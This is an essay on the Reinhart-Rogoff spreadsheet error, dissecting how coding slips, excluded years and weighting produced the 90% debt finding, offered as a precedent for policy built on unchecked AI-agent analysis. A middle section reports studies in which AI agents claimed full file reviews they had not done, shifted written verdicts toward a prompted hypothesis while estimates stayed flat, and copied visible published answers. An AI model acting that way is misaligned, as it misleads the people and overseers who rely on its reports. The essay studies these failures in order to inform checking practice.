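# The Reinhart-Rogoff Spreadsheet Error as a Precedent for Policy Built on Unchecked AI Analysis

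## The 2010 debt study and what counts as checking an analysis

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart, then at the University of Maryland, and Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard University reported that economic growth falls sharply once a country's public debt passes 90% of its GDP. The averaging formulas in their spreadsheet stopped five rows too soon and left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Politicians had cited the finding for three years when Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, obtained the spreadsheet. He and the economists Michael Ash and Robert Pollin reported the error in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013).

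The case is relevant again because governments and companies now act on analyses produced by language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can write prose, formulas and program code. As in 2010, people can base a decision on such an analysis before anyone has redone the arithmetic. The missing rows explain only a small part of the error in the headline number, even though the case is known as a spreadsheet error. Most of it came from choices about data and weighting that the 2010 paper did not disclose.

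### What the study measured

Reinhart and Rogoff studied whether high public debt goes together with slow growth and high inflation. The question was topical because the financial crisis of 2007–2009 had left many governments owing far more than before. Earlier researchers had struggled to find more than two or three decades of public debt figures even for many rich countries, but Reinhart and Rogoff had over 3,700 annual observations from 44 countries, spanning about 200 years. The figures relevant here cover 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009.

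The method needs no statistics beyond averaging. Reinhart and Rogoff took public debt as a percentage of GDP for every country-year (one country's data for one year, such as Belgium in 1990). They sorted the country-years into four bands: up to 30% (443 country-years), 30 to 60% (442), 60 to 90% (199), and above 90% (96). Then they compared how fast the economies in each band had grown.

Within each band, Reinhart and Rogoff first averaged each country's own years, then averaged the resulting country figures, counting every country equally. Under this method, called country weighting, the United Kingdom's 19 years in the top band and the United States' four each supplied one number to the final average. The alternative, country-year weighting, counts every year equally, so the British record would weigh almost five times as much as the American one. Either procedure is possible, but Herndon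 and colleagues object that the 2010 paper neither explains nor justifies the one it used.

| Public debt as a share of GDP | Average yearly growth, 20 advanced economies, 1946–2009 |
|---|---|
| Up to 30% | 4.1% |
| 30–60% | 2.8% |
| 60–90% | 2.8% |
| Above 90% | −0.1% |

These are the published averages, from an appendix to the working-paper version; the journal article showed only a bar chart. Average growth hardly varies when debt is between 30% and 90% of GDP, but on these figures the average economy with debt above 90%, in the last row, was shrinking slightly. The median, or middle value, is less sensitive to extreme cases and fell much less, by roughly one percentage point.

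The study's design had two limits that were visible from the start. The paper described an association, and Reinhart and Rogoff wrote that they would not try to determine how the debts had built up. Heavy debt might slow growth, but a recession can also raise a debt ratio by cutting tax revenue. The result also depended on comparing averages across debt bands whose boundaries Reinhart and Rogoff had chosen.

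### How a formula stops short

A spreadsheet formula specifies a range by its first and last cells. AVERAGE(B30:B49), for example, averages any numbers in rows 30 to 49 of column B, which can hold data for 20 countries. AVERAGE(B30:B44) covers only 15. Anyone can enter the shorter range by accident, by releasing the mouse too early or by adding rows after writing the formula.

In the 2010 workbook, the post-war figures were in rows 30 to 49, but the formulas stopped at row 44. The figures for the period since 1790 were in rows 5 to 24, but their formulas stopped at row 19. Herndon and colleagues report both ranges. The cell shows a believable growth rate whether or not the formula includes every row, and people can see the range only if they select the cell.

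### How a language model produces an analysis

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. On its own it can produce only text, so a growth rate in its answer may not come from any calculation. It becomes an AI agent when a surrounding program runs the commands it writes and adds each result to its input, which the model then uses to decide what to do next.

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes how coding agents are used in empirical research. A researcher puts the data files in a folder, starts the agent and states a question, such as how a minimum wage affects employment. The instructions may specify the statistical design in detail or amount to "find me something interesting". The agent inspects the files, writes code, runs preliminary analyses, revises them and settles on an estimate to report. The practice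 is already common in Reinhart and Rogoff's profession. The paper cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists said they regularly used such agents.

Much of data analysis consists of decisions that the research question leaves open. In the experiment behind *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), each agent received a hypothesis, a dataset and the quantity to estimate. It decided how to clean the data, how to treat missing values, which variables to include and what kind of statistical model to fit, then returned its code with a narrative report. Human analysts make the same decisions. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) raises the concern that agents make them quickly and cheaply, so someone can try many combinations and report the one that supports a preferred claim.

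The agent's final report may not show any of this, because the model writes it separately from the log, which records every command and result. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review folders of files, then compared their reports with logs of which files they had read from. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread, and 80.4% of those incomplete runs ended in a report that either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The tasks were file reviews, so the percentages do not carry over to data analysis, but the reason to distrust a report as a record of what the agent did still applies.

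A report's conclusions can also stop matching its own numbers. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents analysed a well-known question about immigration and social policy. When the prompt pushed for confirmation, the share of one agent's written verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. Someone who read only the verdicts would have concluded that the evidence had shifted in favour of the hypothesis.

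### Slips, choices and four levels of checking

The kind of fault determines what a check can find. A slip is a mechanical mistake that its author would correct on sight, such as a formula that leaves out rows or a mistyped number. An analytic choice is a decision on which competent analysts may differ, such as which years to include or whether to weight by country or by country-year. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted leaving out the rows in the same month that Herndon and his co-authors posted their critique. They did not concede that weighting by country was wrong, and they had no obligation to, because it can be defended on the grounds that 19 consecutive years in one country are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. Readers cannot debate such a choice if it is not disclosed.

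The Center for Open Science, in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability*, calls the terminology for checking "kind of a mess". Dreber and Johannesson (2025) offer a usable order in *A framework for evaluating reproducibility and replicability in economics*. They separate tests on new data from tests on the original data, and divide the tests on the original data into computational reproducibility (a rerun), recreate reproducibility (an independent recomputation) and robustness reproducibility (a robustness check). Most readers only read the report, which is a weaker check than any of these.

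Reading a paper can reveal a contradiction, an implausible claim or an unexplained method. For example, the main text of the 2010 article gives 1,186 annual observations for the advanced economies, while the note under the chart gives 1,180. But readers can't see the formulas behind the numbers. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) remark in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* that readers of quantitative research will question a study's design, measures and specification, but even sceptical ones ordinarily assume that the reported numbers are those the analysis produced.

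A rerun means running the original code or spreadsheet again on the same data. It catches missing files, code that no longer works, and results copied wrongly into the text. In 2010, a rerun would have found a discrepancy in the 60–90% debt band, where Herndon and colleagues got 3.4% growth from the workbook but the working paper's appendix has 2.8%. It would not have revealed the famous spreadsheet error, a formula range that is too short, because the workbook still contains that range and returns the published −0.1% for the top band. A rerun helps catch that kind of error only if the checker also reads the formulas.

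Success at this level is not guaranteed either. Dreber and Johannesson recall a 1986 attempt to reproduce 54 macroeconomics papers from a single journal. The investigators got data and code for nine and reproduced two.

Rerunning an AI agent's analysis can mean running its saved code again or asking the agent the same question again. Running the saved code again should give the same number. Asking again may produce an entirely different analysis, because a model generates its words partly at random and has no memory of the earlier session. If two such runs agree, that is some evidence that the agent's choices are stable, but not that the code behind either run is right.

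An independent recomputation rebuilds a result from the source data and the written method, without using the original code or aiming at the published answer. A miniature version was open to any reader of the 2010 article with a calculator. The article includes a table for the years 1790–2009 that prints a growth rate for each country in each band, with an average at the bottom. Fourteen countries have a figure in the column for debt of 90% and above. Their average is 2.0%, and the table prints 1.7%. Leave out the first five countries in the alphabet and the average comes to 1.7%. (A full recomputation would start from the yearly data and not from the country figures, but this much takes five minutes.)

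A full recomputation was harder because the historical debt and growth data that Reinhart and Rogoff had posted on their website did not specify which series, years and methods the paper had used. Herndon and colleagues could not reproduce the published results from those files, and came close only after Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet on request in April 2013. A failed recomputation is therefore informative but ambiguous, because the cause may be an error in the original, an undocumented choice, or a mistake by the person checking.

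The condition about not aiming at the published answer matters because AI agents may copy an answer they can see. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents recompute the tables of 48 social-science papers from the original data and a description of the methods. In early trials the agents could see the published results and often copied them, so the team hid the results and the code. The three agents that were then best at matching the direction of the original effects did so in about 85 to 91% of cases. Kohler and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to papers that had not fully specified their methods.

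Miske and colleagues' results show how much harder it is to recompute an analysis than to rerun it. They drew 600 papers from 62 journals and were able to test 145. When they had the original data and code, they matched the published numbers precisely in 75% of papers. When they had the data but no code, they matched 43%, and when they also had to reconstruct the dataset, they matched 11%. The second and third groups were small, the equivalent of about 22 and 40 papers. A mismatch also does not prove the original wrong, since the paper may describe its method in too little detail to follow. But it does mean that a reader who has only the paper often cannot confirm its results.

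A robustness check changes a defensible analytic choice to see whether the conclusion survives. For the 2010 study, the obvious check is to average the top band by country-years instead of by countries. Only this level of checking tests a choice that the author fully disclosed and carried out correctly. It is also easy to do badly. Someone who changed the weighting but kept the workbook's formula range would get a new number that still left out the same five countries.

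No single check would have been enough to assess the 2010 paper. Recomputing the results from the written method would have shown that something was missing, but only a robustness check could show how much the result depended on the weighting. Neither check tests whether debt causes slow growth, which requires other evidence.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the episode is a good guide to AI-produced analysis. The workbook figures can be used to calculate how much each fault contributed, and speeches and budget documents record how the number spread. There are also reported cases of governments and companies relying on AI-produced work, measured error rates for spreadsheets and for analyses written by models, and experiments that give the same data to many models or plant errors to see who notices. Some institutions already require recomputation, and their rules can be compared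 with the 2010 case. For all of this evidence, the question is whether recomputing the number would have caught the fault before anyone acted on it, or whether the fault lay in a choice that an accurate recomputation would have repeated.

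## What the coding error did to the 90 per cent figure

The published growth rate of −0.1% for debt above 90% of GDP is an average of seven numbers, one for each country the formula included. Herndon and colleagues print those numbers and the missing data, so a reader can rebuild the figure with a calculator and correct its errors one at a time. The table lists every country that spent any time in the top debt band between 1946 and 2009.

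| Country | Years with debt above 90% of GDP | Country-years available | Country-years used in 2010 | Growth rate used in 2010 | Growth rate with all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1946–50 | 5 | 0 | – | 3.8% |
| Belgium | 1947, 1984–2005, 2008–09 | 25 | 0 | – | 2.6% |
| Canada | 1946–50 | 5 | 0 | – | 3.0% |
| Greece | 1991–2009 | 19 | 19 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Ireland | 1983–89 | 7 | 7 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
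| Italy | 1993–2001, 2009 | 10 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Japan | 1999–2009 | 11 | 11 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| New Zealand | 1946–49, 1951 | 5 | 1 | −7.9% | 2.6% |
| United Kingdom | 1946–64 | 19 | 19 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| United States | 1946–49 | 4 | 4 | −2.0% | −2.0% |
| All | | 110 | 71 | −0.1% (country weighting) | 2.2% (country-year weighting) |

### From −0.1% to 2.2%

The seven growth rates used in 2010 add up to −0.5. Divided by seven, that is −0.07, which rounds to the published −0.1%.

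One of the seven is a copying slip. New Zealand's own sheet in the workbook gives −7.6%, but the summary sheet has −7.9%. With the right number, the average is 0.0%.

The coding error dropped five countries, but only Belgium's omission changed the average for the top debt band. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% of GDP in these years, and the high-debt years of Australia and Canada were already missing for a different reason. Adding Belgium's 2.6% as an eighth number brings the average to 0.3%, so readers would still have seen a collapse in growth above the 90% line if someone had corrected the formula before publication.

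Separately from the coding error, Reinhart and Rogoff left out some early post-war years: 1946–50 for Australia and Canada, and 1946–49 for New Zealand. The workbook contained the figures for those years, but the calculation did not use them and the paper did not mention the omission. Restoring them raises the average from 0.3% to 1.9%, by far the largest change from any single correction.

Most of that step comes from New Zealand. Its growth rates were 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8% in the four omitted years, and −7.6% in 1951, the only year the calculation kept. The five years average 2.6%. Restoring New Zealand's years alone would raise the overall figure from 0.3% to about 1.6%, and Australia and Canada account for the rest. Herndon and colleagues write that New Zealand's early post-war years can move the result by almost two percentage points, but their own country figures support a change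 of about one and a half points at most.

The last correction weights every country-year equally, which brings average growth across all 110 to 2.2%. Belgium now has 23% of the weight and the United States less than 4%, whereas each had a tenth before.

### How much each fault contributed

How much each correction changes the average depends on the order in which the corrections are made. Changing the weighting added only 0.3 points above, but it came last, after the missing years had been restored. Herndon and colleagues therefore recalculated the average for every combination of the three main faults.

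| Faults present in the calculation | Average growth, debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Coding error only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Country weighting only | 1.9% |
| Coding error and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Coding error and country weighting | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and country weighting | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |

(The New Zealand copying slip accounts for the remaining 0.1 point.)

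Each of the three faults alone lowers the growth figure by 0.3 points. Together they lower it by 2.2, far more than the sum of their separate effects. Most of that drop comes from combining the excluded years with country weighting, which lowers the figure by 1.9 points. The exclusions reduced New Zealand's record to a single terrible year, and country weighting then gave that year as much influence as 19 British ones. Either choice alone would have left growth at 1.9%.

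A fair way to divide the 2.2 points is to introduce the faults in each of the six possible orders and average what each one adds, a result game theorists call the Shapley value. The coding error lowers growth by 0.3 points in the two orders where it comes first, by 0.2 when it comes second after the exclusions, by 0.5 when it comes second after country weighting, and by 0.3 in the two orders where it comes last. Its average is 0.32, compared with 0.87 for the excluded years and 1.02 for country weighting. These shares are calculated from the published table and do not appear in Herndon and colleagues' paper. Because the table gives growth to one decimal place, each share could be off by about a tenth of a point.

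By this calculation, the coding error accounts for about 0.3 of the 2.2 points, or one-seventh. The excluded years account for about 0.9 and the weighting for about 1.0.

Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, called the coding error minor and attributed most of the difference to weighting. Pollin and Ash rejected that account in *Reply to Prof. Hamilton regarding "Reinhart-Rogoff Data Problems"* and said that the combination of faults produced the result. The table supports Pollin and Ash, because weighting makes a difference of 1.6 points if the excluded years stay out but only 0.3 if they are put back. Pollin (2014) agrees with Rogoff that the coding error was minor, and accepts in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication* that it would not have been worth discussing if it had been the only problem.

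### What Reinhart and Rogoff conceded

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the coding error almost immediately. In a statement dated 16 April 2013, reprinted in Retraction Watch's *Influential Reinhart-Rogoff economics paper suffers spreadsheet error* (2013), they maintained that the evidence still fitted their original interpretation. The journal did not retract the paper. In a longer reply the next day, *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, they called the omission "a significant lapse on our part" but denied that it affected the paper's central message.

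These replies also contained errors. Reinhart and Rogoff said the problem did not affect the paper's country-by-country table, which covers the years since 1790, but the formulas for that period also stopped five rows short. They acknowledged this on 5 May in a formal correction, *Errata* (2013). The comparison table in both April replies also gives median growth in the 30–60% band as 3.9%, where the paper had 3.0%. James Hamilton, an econometrician at the University of California, San Diego, copied that table, including the mistyped figure, into his own commentary on the dispute, Econbrowser's *Reinhart-Rogoff data problems*.

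With the formula repaired and the excluded years still out, Reinhart and Rogoff's *Errata* give average growth of 2.5% for the 60–90% band, while Herndon and colleagues get 3.0% from the working spreadsheet. Neither text explains the difference, which matters because the supposed drop at 90% is the gap between this band and the next one.

### The missing years

Herndon and colleagues called the omissions "selective exclusion", and Reinhart and Rogoff objected in the strongest terms. They explained that they were still assembling the dataset in 2010, had only just added New Zealand's figures for the years around the Second World War, and had not yet checked whether those figures were comparable with later ones.

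This is believable for a dataset built by hand from archives. Reinhart and Rogoff also left out Spanish growth for 1959–1980 because their sources disagreed. Spain had low debt and grew by 6.1% a year in that period, so including it would have raised average growth in the lowest debt band by 0.2 to 0.3 points and made high debt look worse by comparison. This omission suggests that they were not picking data to suit the conclusion.

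But the explanation does not account for which data stayed in. If New Zealand's post-war figures were too uncertain to use, it is hard to see why the 1951 figure was kept. The United States also stayed in for 1946–49, when its economy was winding down from war production and shrank in three years out of four, including by 10.9% in 1946. Australia and Canada, which were growing in the same period, were left out. Pollin wrote in January 2014 that Reinhart and Rogoff had still not explained this difference in treatment.

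Reinhart and Rogoff's explanation of the New Zealand gap also changed. In April 2013 they attributed it to data they had not yet checked. The *Errata* describe the addition of 1948 and 1949 as "a coding correction", since a summary table in the original workbook listed those years as included. In October Rogoff wrote that they had excluded observations about which they were still uncertain. The gap was thus explained as unfinished work, as a mistake and as an analytic choice. An outsider with only the finished paper could not have known that the gap existed or which explanation was correct.

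The correction also seems to have been partial. With the original growth data, the *Errata* put the final average for the top band at 1.0%. Adding only 1948 and 1949 to New Zealand's record, which already included 1951, gives exactly that figure. Restoring every available year would have given 1.9% under Reinhart and Rogoff's own weighting. The early post-war years for Australia and Canada, and the first two for New Zealand, were apparently still missing.

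### A boom in the wrong year

The most influential number in the calculation, New Zealand's growth rate, may also have been wrong at its source. Reinhart and Rogoff took it from a widely used historical database compiled by the economist Angus Maddison, which shows a boom in 1950 and a slump in 1951. New Zealand's own historical statistics put the boom in 1951, with growth of 13.9% to 15.6%, and the slump in 1952. The *Errata* leave open which dating is right. Wool prices had soared, but a dock strike began in February 1951 and lasted almost half a year. Official GDP figures start only in 1955. Rogoff later called the Maddison figure a probable transcription error.

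Changing New Zealand's figure from −7.9% to 13.9%, with every other fault in the 2010 spreadsheet left in place, raises the average for the top debt band to 3.0%. This one cell moves the band from stagnation to healthy growth, above the 2.8% published for the band below.

Silverberg (2013), writing on an economics blog, found that the 90% boundary also affected the New Zealand result. The country's debt ratio dipped below 88% in 1950, so the boom year in the original data fell into the 60–90% band and the slump year into the top one. This may not be a coincidence. GDP is the denominator of the debt ratio, so a boom tends to lower the ratio and a slump tends to raise it, even if the government borrows nothing.

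None of the ordinary checks on the 2010 paper would have caught a misdated boom, because a rerun and an independent recomputation from the same database both use the same number. Herndon and colleagues also used −7.6% for 1951 in their corrected average. This had little effect on their result because the year was one of 110 observations. Replacing it with 13.9% would raise their 2.2% average by only 0.2 points.

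### Which weighting is right

Reinhart and Rogoff defended country weighting as the natural method. They did not want Greece, with 19 years of high debt, to dominate the average, and warned that the post-war record would otherwise "quickly reduce to the experiences of Greece and Japan". Herndon and colleagues' figures do not support this. With all the data included, Greece and Japan together account for 27% of the country-years in the top band, while Belgium alone accounts for 23%.

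Country weighting can also inflate a band's average. In the data since 1790, Norway spent only one year in the 60–90% band, 1946, when it was recovering from occupation and grew by 10.2%. That year counts as much in the band's average as 47 years of Spanish data. The method therefore overstated growth at moderately high debt, which exaggerated the drop at 90%.

Country-year weighting also has a weakness, which Herndon and colleagues concede. Growth in one year resembles growth in the year before, which is called serial correlation. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation between neighbouring years is 0.5 and fades at the same rate over longer gaps. Nineteen consecutive years then give about as precise an estimate of a country's average as seven independent years would. On that assumption, Britain's 19 years should count for about seven times as much as New Zealand's single year, rather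 than 19 times as much.

Hamilton raised a separate point. Country-year weighting makes sense if every country with high debt has the same expected growth rate, so that each year anywhere is another measurement of one quantity. If countries differ for reasons of their own, extra Greek years say more and more about Greece and little about the typical country. In a follow-up, Econbrowser's *Reinhart-Rogoff and Herndon-Ash-Pollin*, he recommended a random-effects estimate, which allows for both possibilities. In its simplest form, a country with *n* years gets a weight proportional to

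*n* / (*n* + *k*)

where *k* is the variance of growth from year to year within a country, divided by the variance of long-run growth between countries. If countries differ greatly, *k* is close to zero and they all count almost equally. If they hardly differ, *k* is very large and the weights become proportional to the number of years. Hamilton expected the best estimate to lie between the two published ones, and thought it "quite unjustified" to call Reinhart and Rogoff's method deeply flawed.

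He did not publish a number, but the country figures are enough for a rough estimate. With *k* set at 5 only for illustration and all 110 country-years included, average growth in the top band is 2.0%. The result could hardly differ much from that, since the two extreme methods give 1.9% and 2.2%. If only Belgium is restored and the excluded years stay out, the same weights give 1.4%, compared with 0.3% under country weighting.

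Both sides had a respectable statistical argument, and with complete data the choice of weighting would hardly have mattered. It mattered in 2010 because some years were missing from the data. A robustness check that changed the weighting would have exposed the problem immediately. With the formula repaired but the years still missing, the change moves the answer from 0.3% to 1.9%. From a difference that large, an analyst can tell that a few observations are driving the result, even before knowing which ones.

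### Means and medians

In their second long reply, *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), the two economists argued that the disputed average had never been their main result. They preferred the median and said they had used only the median in public discussions. They could cite the paper's opening, which puts median growth above the 90% line at "about one percent lower than otherwise". The same sentence also puts mean growth at "several percent lower", which their replies do not quote.

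The same faults had affected the median as well. The *Errata* and Herndon and colleagues give the following corrected values.

| Median growth, 1946–2009 | Debt 60–90% | Debt above 90% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published in 2010 | 2.9% | 1.6% | 1.3 |
| Coding error corrected | 2.9% | 1.9% | 1.0 |
| *Errata*, final version with the original New Zealand series | 2.9% | 1.9% | 1.0 |
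| *Errata*, final version with the replacement series | 2.9% | 2.5% | 0.4 |
| Herndon and colleagues, all data, country-year weighting | 2.9% | 2.3% | 0.6 |

Pollin emphasizes the 0.4-point gap because it comes from Reinhart and Rogoff's own corrected data and weighting. It is less than half the one percentage point they continued to defend. But he and his co-authors do not report the alternative in the same document, which uses the original series and gives a gap of a full point. The median is safer than the mean, but it still moves by 0.6 points depending on the dates assigned to a wool boom.

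Reinhart and Rogoff also argued that even one percentage point of annual growth matters a lot. Periods of high debt in their long-run data last 23 years on average, and Reinhart and Rogoff calculated that growing one point below trend for that long would leave output roughly 25% below trend. With compounding, the figure is closer to 20%, but the argument is sound, because a small annual difference adds up if debt causes it and it lasts.

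Reinhart and Rogoff also cited a 2012 paper they wrote with Vincent Reinhart, which covers the years since 1800 and leaves out episodes shorter than five years. It found average growth of 3.5% with debt below 90% and 2.3% or 2.4% above it (their replies give both numbers). The paper did not have the coding error, and its result for high debt is close to Herndon and colleagues' 2.2%. Rogoff complained that the critique did not mention it. Pollin answered that a replication tests one paper and does not survey a literature, and that nobody had withdrawn the 2010 figures.

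By the end of 2013, both sides' numbers showed somewhat slower growth in countries with high debt. The two sides still disagreed on how much slower, and the corrected data gave little support for a threshold at 90% of GDP.

### Whether growth changes at a threshold

Reinhart and Rogoff said they had never meant 90% as a sharp threshold. In an online article of August 2010 they compared it to a speed limit, since the risk of a crash does not jump from unlikely at 54 miles per hour to near certain at 56. But the original paper had encouraged readers to see a sharp threshold by stating that there was "no obvious link between debt and growth" until debt reached 90%.

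Herndon and colleagues divided the top band in two, at 120%, to look for a break. Growth from 1946 to 2009 averaged 3.2% with debt of 60–90%, 2.4% with debt of 90–120%, and 1.6% above that. In the data since 1790, growth averaged 2.5% in both the 60–90% and 90–120% bands. They also fitted a smooth curve to the post-war country-years, which could bend at any level of debt. The curve fell most steeply at the low end, from almost 5% growth with no debt to just over 3% with debt of 30%. Between 38% and 117%, they could not reject the hypothesis that average growth was constant at 3%.

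The pattern also weakened over time. From 2000 to 2009, growth averaged 1.3% in the 60–90% band and 1.7% above 90%. Herndon and colleagues consider this the most relevant evidence for current policy, but it rests on 31 country-years of high debt in Belgium, Greece, Italy and Japan. The difference between the two averages is, roughly speaking, smaller than the standard error of either one, so the decade's data are weak evidence in either direction.

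In the *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff restricted the data to 1955–2012 to remove the distortions of demobilisation and reconstruction. Average growth then falls from 4.5% in the lowest debt band to 3.1%, 2.2% and 1.4% in the higher ones. These figures are stronger evidence of a link between debt and growth than those from 2010, because they do not depend on New Zealand in 1951 or the United States in 1946. The decline is also fairly even, with the largest drop at 30% and the smallest at 90%.

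Later researchers have found thresholds at many different debt levels. In *Do Higher Public Debt Levels Reduce Economic Growth?* (2021), Philipp Heimberger of the Vienna Institute for International Economic Studies reviews several studies that put the threshold close to 90%, and others in which it varies by country or does not appear. He also compared the published thresholds statistically and found no universal value, and the estimates changed with the choice of data and method. Jack Salmon interprets the literature differently in a summary published in August 2025 by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. He counted 48 studies that had looked for a threshold, of which 42 found one, with a mean of 75–80% of GDP for advanced economies.

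A mean of that kind is a poor guide to any particular country if the true thresholds are far apart, and the most detailed recent estimates suggest that they are. In *Explaining cross-country heterogeneity in debt overhang thresholds*, a brief based on a 2026 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Bhattacharya, Goumilevski and colleagues estimated a separate threshold for each of 105 countries. Their model lets the effect of extra debt on growth change with the level of debt, and the threshold is the point at which the effect turns negative. They used a Kalman filter, which revises an estimate as each new observation arrives, so a country's threshold could change over time.

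A country's threshold rarely moved much, but among high-income countries thresholds ranged from about 33% of GDP to more than 200%. Countries with a good repayment record, stronger institutions and larger domestic financial sectors tended to have higher ones. Bhattacharya and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation, and they advise against applying a uniform benchmark. The 90% line was a uniform benchmark for 20 countries.

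### Whether debt slows growth or slow growth raises debt

None of these averages, corrected or not, rules out reverse causation, in which slow growth raises debt ratios. Hamilton, who defended Reinhart and Rogoff on weighting, considered reverse causation a much more legitimate question than the one about averages.

Reinhart and Rogoff answered that periods of high debt last much longer than recessions. They average 23 years, which is hard to explain by a slump that ends after two or three. This counts against the simplest version of reverse causation, but some economies grow slowly for decades for other reasons, such as an ageing population, and their debt ratios would rise too.

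Researchers often compare debt at the start of a period with growth afterwards. In Heimberger's account, Kumar and Woo did this in 2010 and found that a debt ratio ten percentage points higher went with annual growth about 0.25 points lower. They used further statistical techniques to deal with reverse causation and still found that more debt slowed growth. But governments and lenders can anticipate slow growth, so the timing alone does not show that debt causes it.

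Panizza and Presbitero, whose 2014 study Heimberger also describes, looked for changes in debt unrelated to a country's growth prospects. When a government owes money in foreign currency, a shift in the exchange rate automatically changes its debt ratio. They used these shifts to isolate the effect of debt, and the link with growth disappeared. The method depends on the assumption that exchange rates affect growth only through debt, which is debatable for a trading economy. Ash and colleagues examined the timing of debt and growth in several well-known datasets and reported in 2020 that the relationship had been close to zero since the 1970s.

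Miles Kimball and Yichuan Wang reached a similar conclusion using Reinhart and Rogoff's own data. In *After Crunching Reinhart and Rogoff's Data*, published in Quartz, they tried to remove the effect of slow growth on debt and focused on long-run effects. They found no evidence that high debt slows growth, though they acknowledged that no method perfectly separates debt's effect on growth from growth's effect on debt.

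A global recession raises debt and lowers growth in many countries at once, and a comparison across countries can make this look like an effect of debt. Casalin, Fazio and Sleibi (2026), in *Global shocks and the debt-growth nexus*, separated these common movements from those specific to each country. They found that global shocks drove much of the variation in public debt, and that allowing for them changed both the size and the statistical significance of the link between debt and growth.

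### What the combined studies find

Heimberger's meta-analysis pooled 826 estimates from 48 studies. On a simple average, a debt ratio ten percentage points higher goes with annual growth 0.14 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.18). He then tested for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to favour certain results. As he explains in wiiw's *Do higher public debt ratios really reduce economic growth?*, the literature contains fewer estimates near or above zero than the spread of results would suggest. After correcting for this, he could no longer rule out an effect of zero. Studies that dealt with reverse causation also tended to find less harm.

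D'Andrea (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Debt-Growth Relationship*, pooled 422 estimates from 32 studies. She too found a negative average, large differences between results and signs of publication bias.

Salmon's meta-analysis finds almost the same average effect as Heimberger's: growth falls by 0.134 percentage points for every ten points of debt. Salmon treats this as a real cost and calculates that the rise in American debt since before the pandemic had lowered growth in 2025 by 0.27 points. The two surveys disagree mainly about whether to take the average at face value. Heimberger's tests for publication bias and reverse causation give good reason to doubt it, although they do not show that the true effect is zero.

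Slips still appear in this literature. A later version of Salmon's text (Salmon 2026), reposted on a blog in January, puts the loss above the threshold at 3.3 basis points per point of debt and adds "0.33%" in brackets. The correct conversion is 0.033%, so anyone who copied the percentage into a budget forecast would overstate the effect tenfold. Any reader who knows what a basis point is could spot the mistake.

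Even read pessimistically, this research implies a much smaller slowdown than the 2010 averages did. If Heimberger's uncorrected association were entirely causal, a country whose debt ratio rose from 75% to 105% would grow about 0.4 percentage points more slowly each year. The published table put the difference between the bands containing those two ratios at 2.9 percentage points.

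## How the figure reached budgets and speeches before anyone recomputed it

Reinhart and Rogoff released their study in January 2010 as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which circulates economists' papers before journals accept them. On 28 January they presented the finding in a *Financial Times* opinion piece, "Why we should expect low growth amid debt", more than three months before a journal printed the study.

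The journal version came out in May 2010 in the *American Economic Review*'s *Papers & Proceedings* issue, which prints short papers from the American Economic Association's annual meeting without the journal's ordinary refereeing. Some accounts wrongly call the study peer reviewed. Refereeing might not have helped much, since referees seldom rebuild an author's calculations, but readers who saw the journal's name could easily assume the paper had received more scrutiny than it had.

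In April the NBER's digest had already summarized Reinhart and Rogoff's result in plain language for a wider audience. It reported that median growth in the advanced economies fell by half between the lowest debt band and the highest. This comparison exaggerates the importance of the 90% line, because nearly half of the fall came at the 30% line. The published medians were 4.2% with debt below 30% of GDP, about 3% in both middle bands and 1.6% above 90%.

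### From an association to a cause

In the paper's conclusion, Reinhart and Rogoff wrote that high debt is "associated with notably lower growth outcomes", which claims only that the two occur together, but elsewhere they wrote of "the nonlinear effect of debt on growth", which treats debt as the cause. In *Debt and Growth Revisited* (August 2010), they described their aim as providing "stylized facts", the economists' term for broad regularities in data. Herndon and colleagues think Reinhart and Rogoff intended the causal reading and that their whole analysis starts from the premise that debt slows growth.

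George Osborne used the study as the British Conservatives' finance spokesman in opposition, before the May 2010 general election made him Chancellor of the Exchequer. According to Central Banking's *High debt heralds new rate policy*, he cited it as showing that a debt trap became an imminent risk once national debt reached 90% of GDP. In a debt trap, a government has to keep borrowing to pay the interest on its existing debt. Reinhart and Rogoff had measured growth and inflation but had not tested for debt traps. They suggested that interest rates might rise suddenly as a country approached the limit of what lenders would tolerate, but qualified this with the word "presumably".

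Osborne added that Britain was already above 90% if one counted various off-balance-sheet liabilities. But the study's ratio covers only gross central government debt and excludes debts that a government has merely guaranteed. He was comparing a wide measure of British debt with a threshold calculated from a narrow one. The definition is in the paper's first footnote, so anyone could have noticed the mismatch without seeing the spreadsheet.

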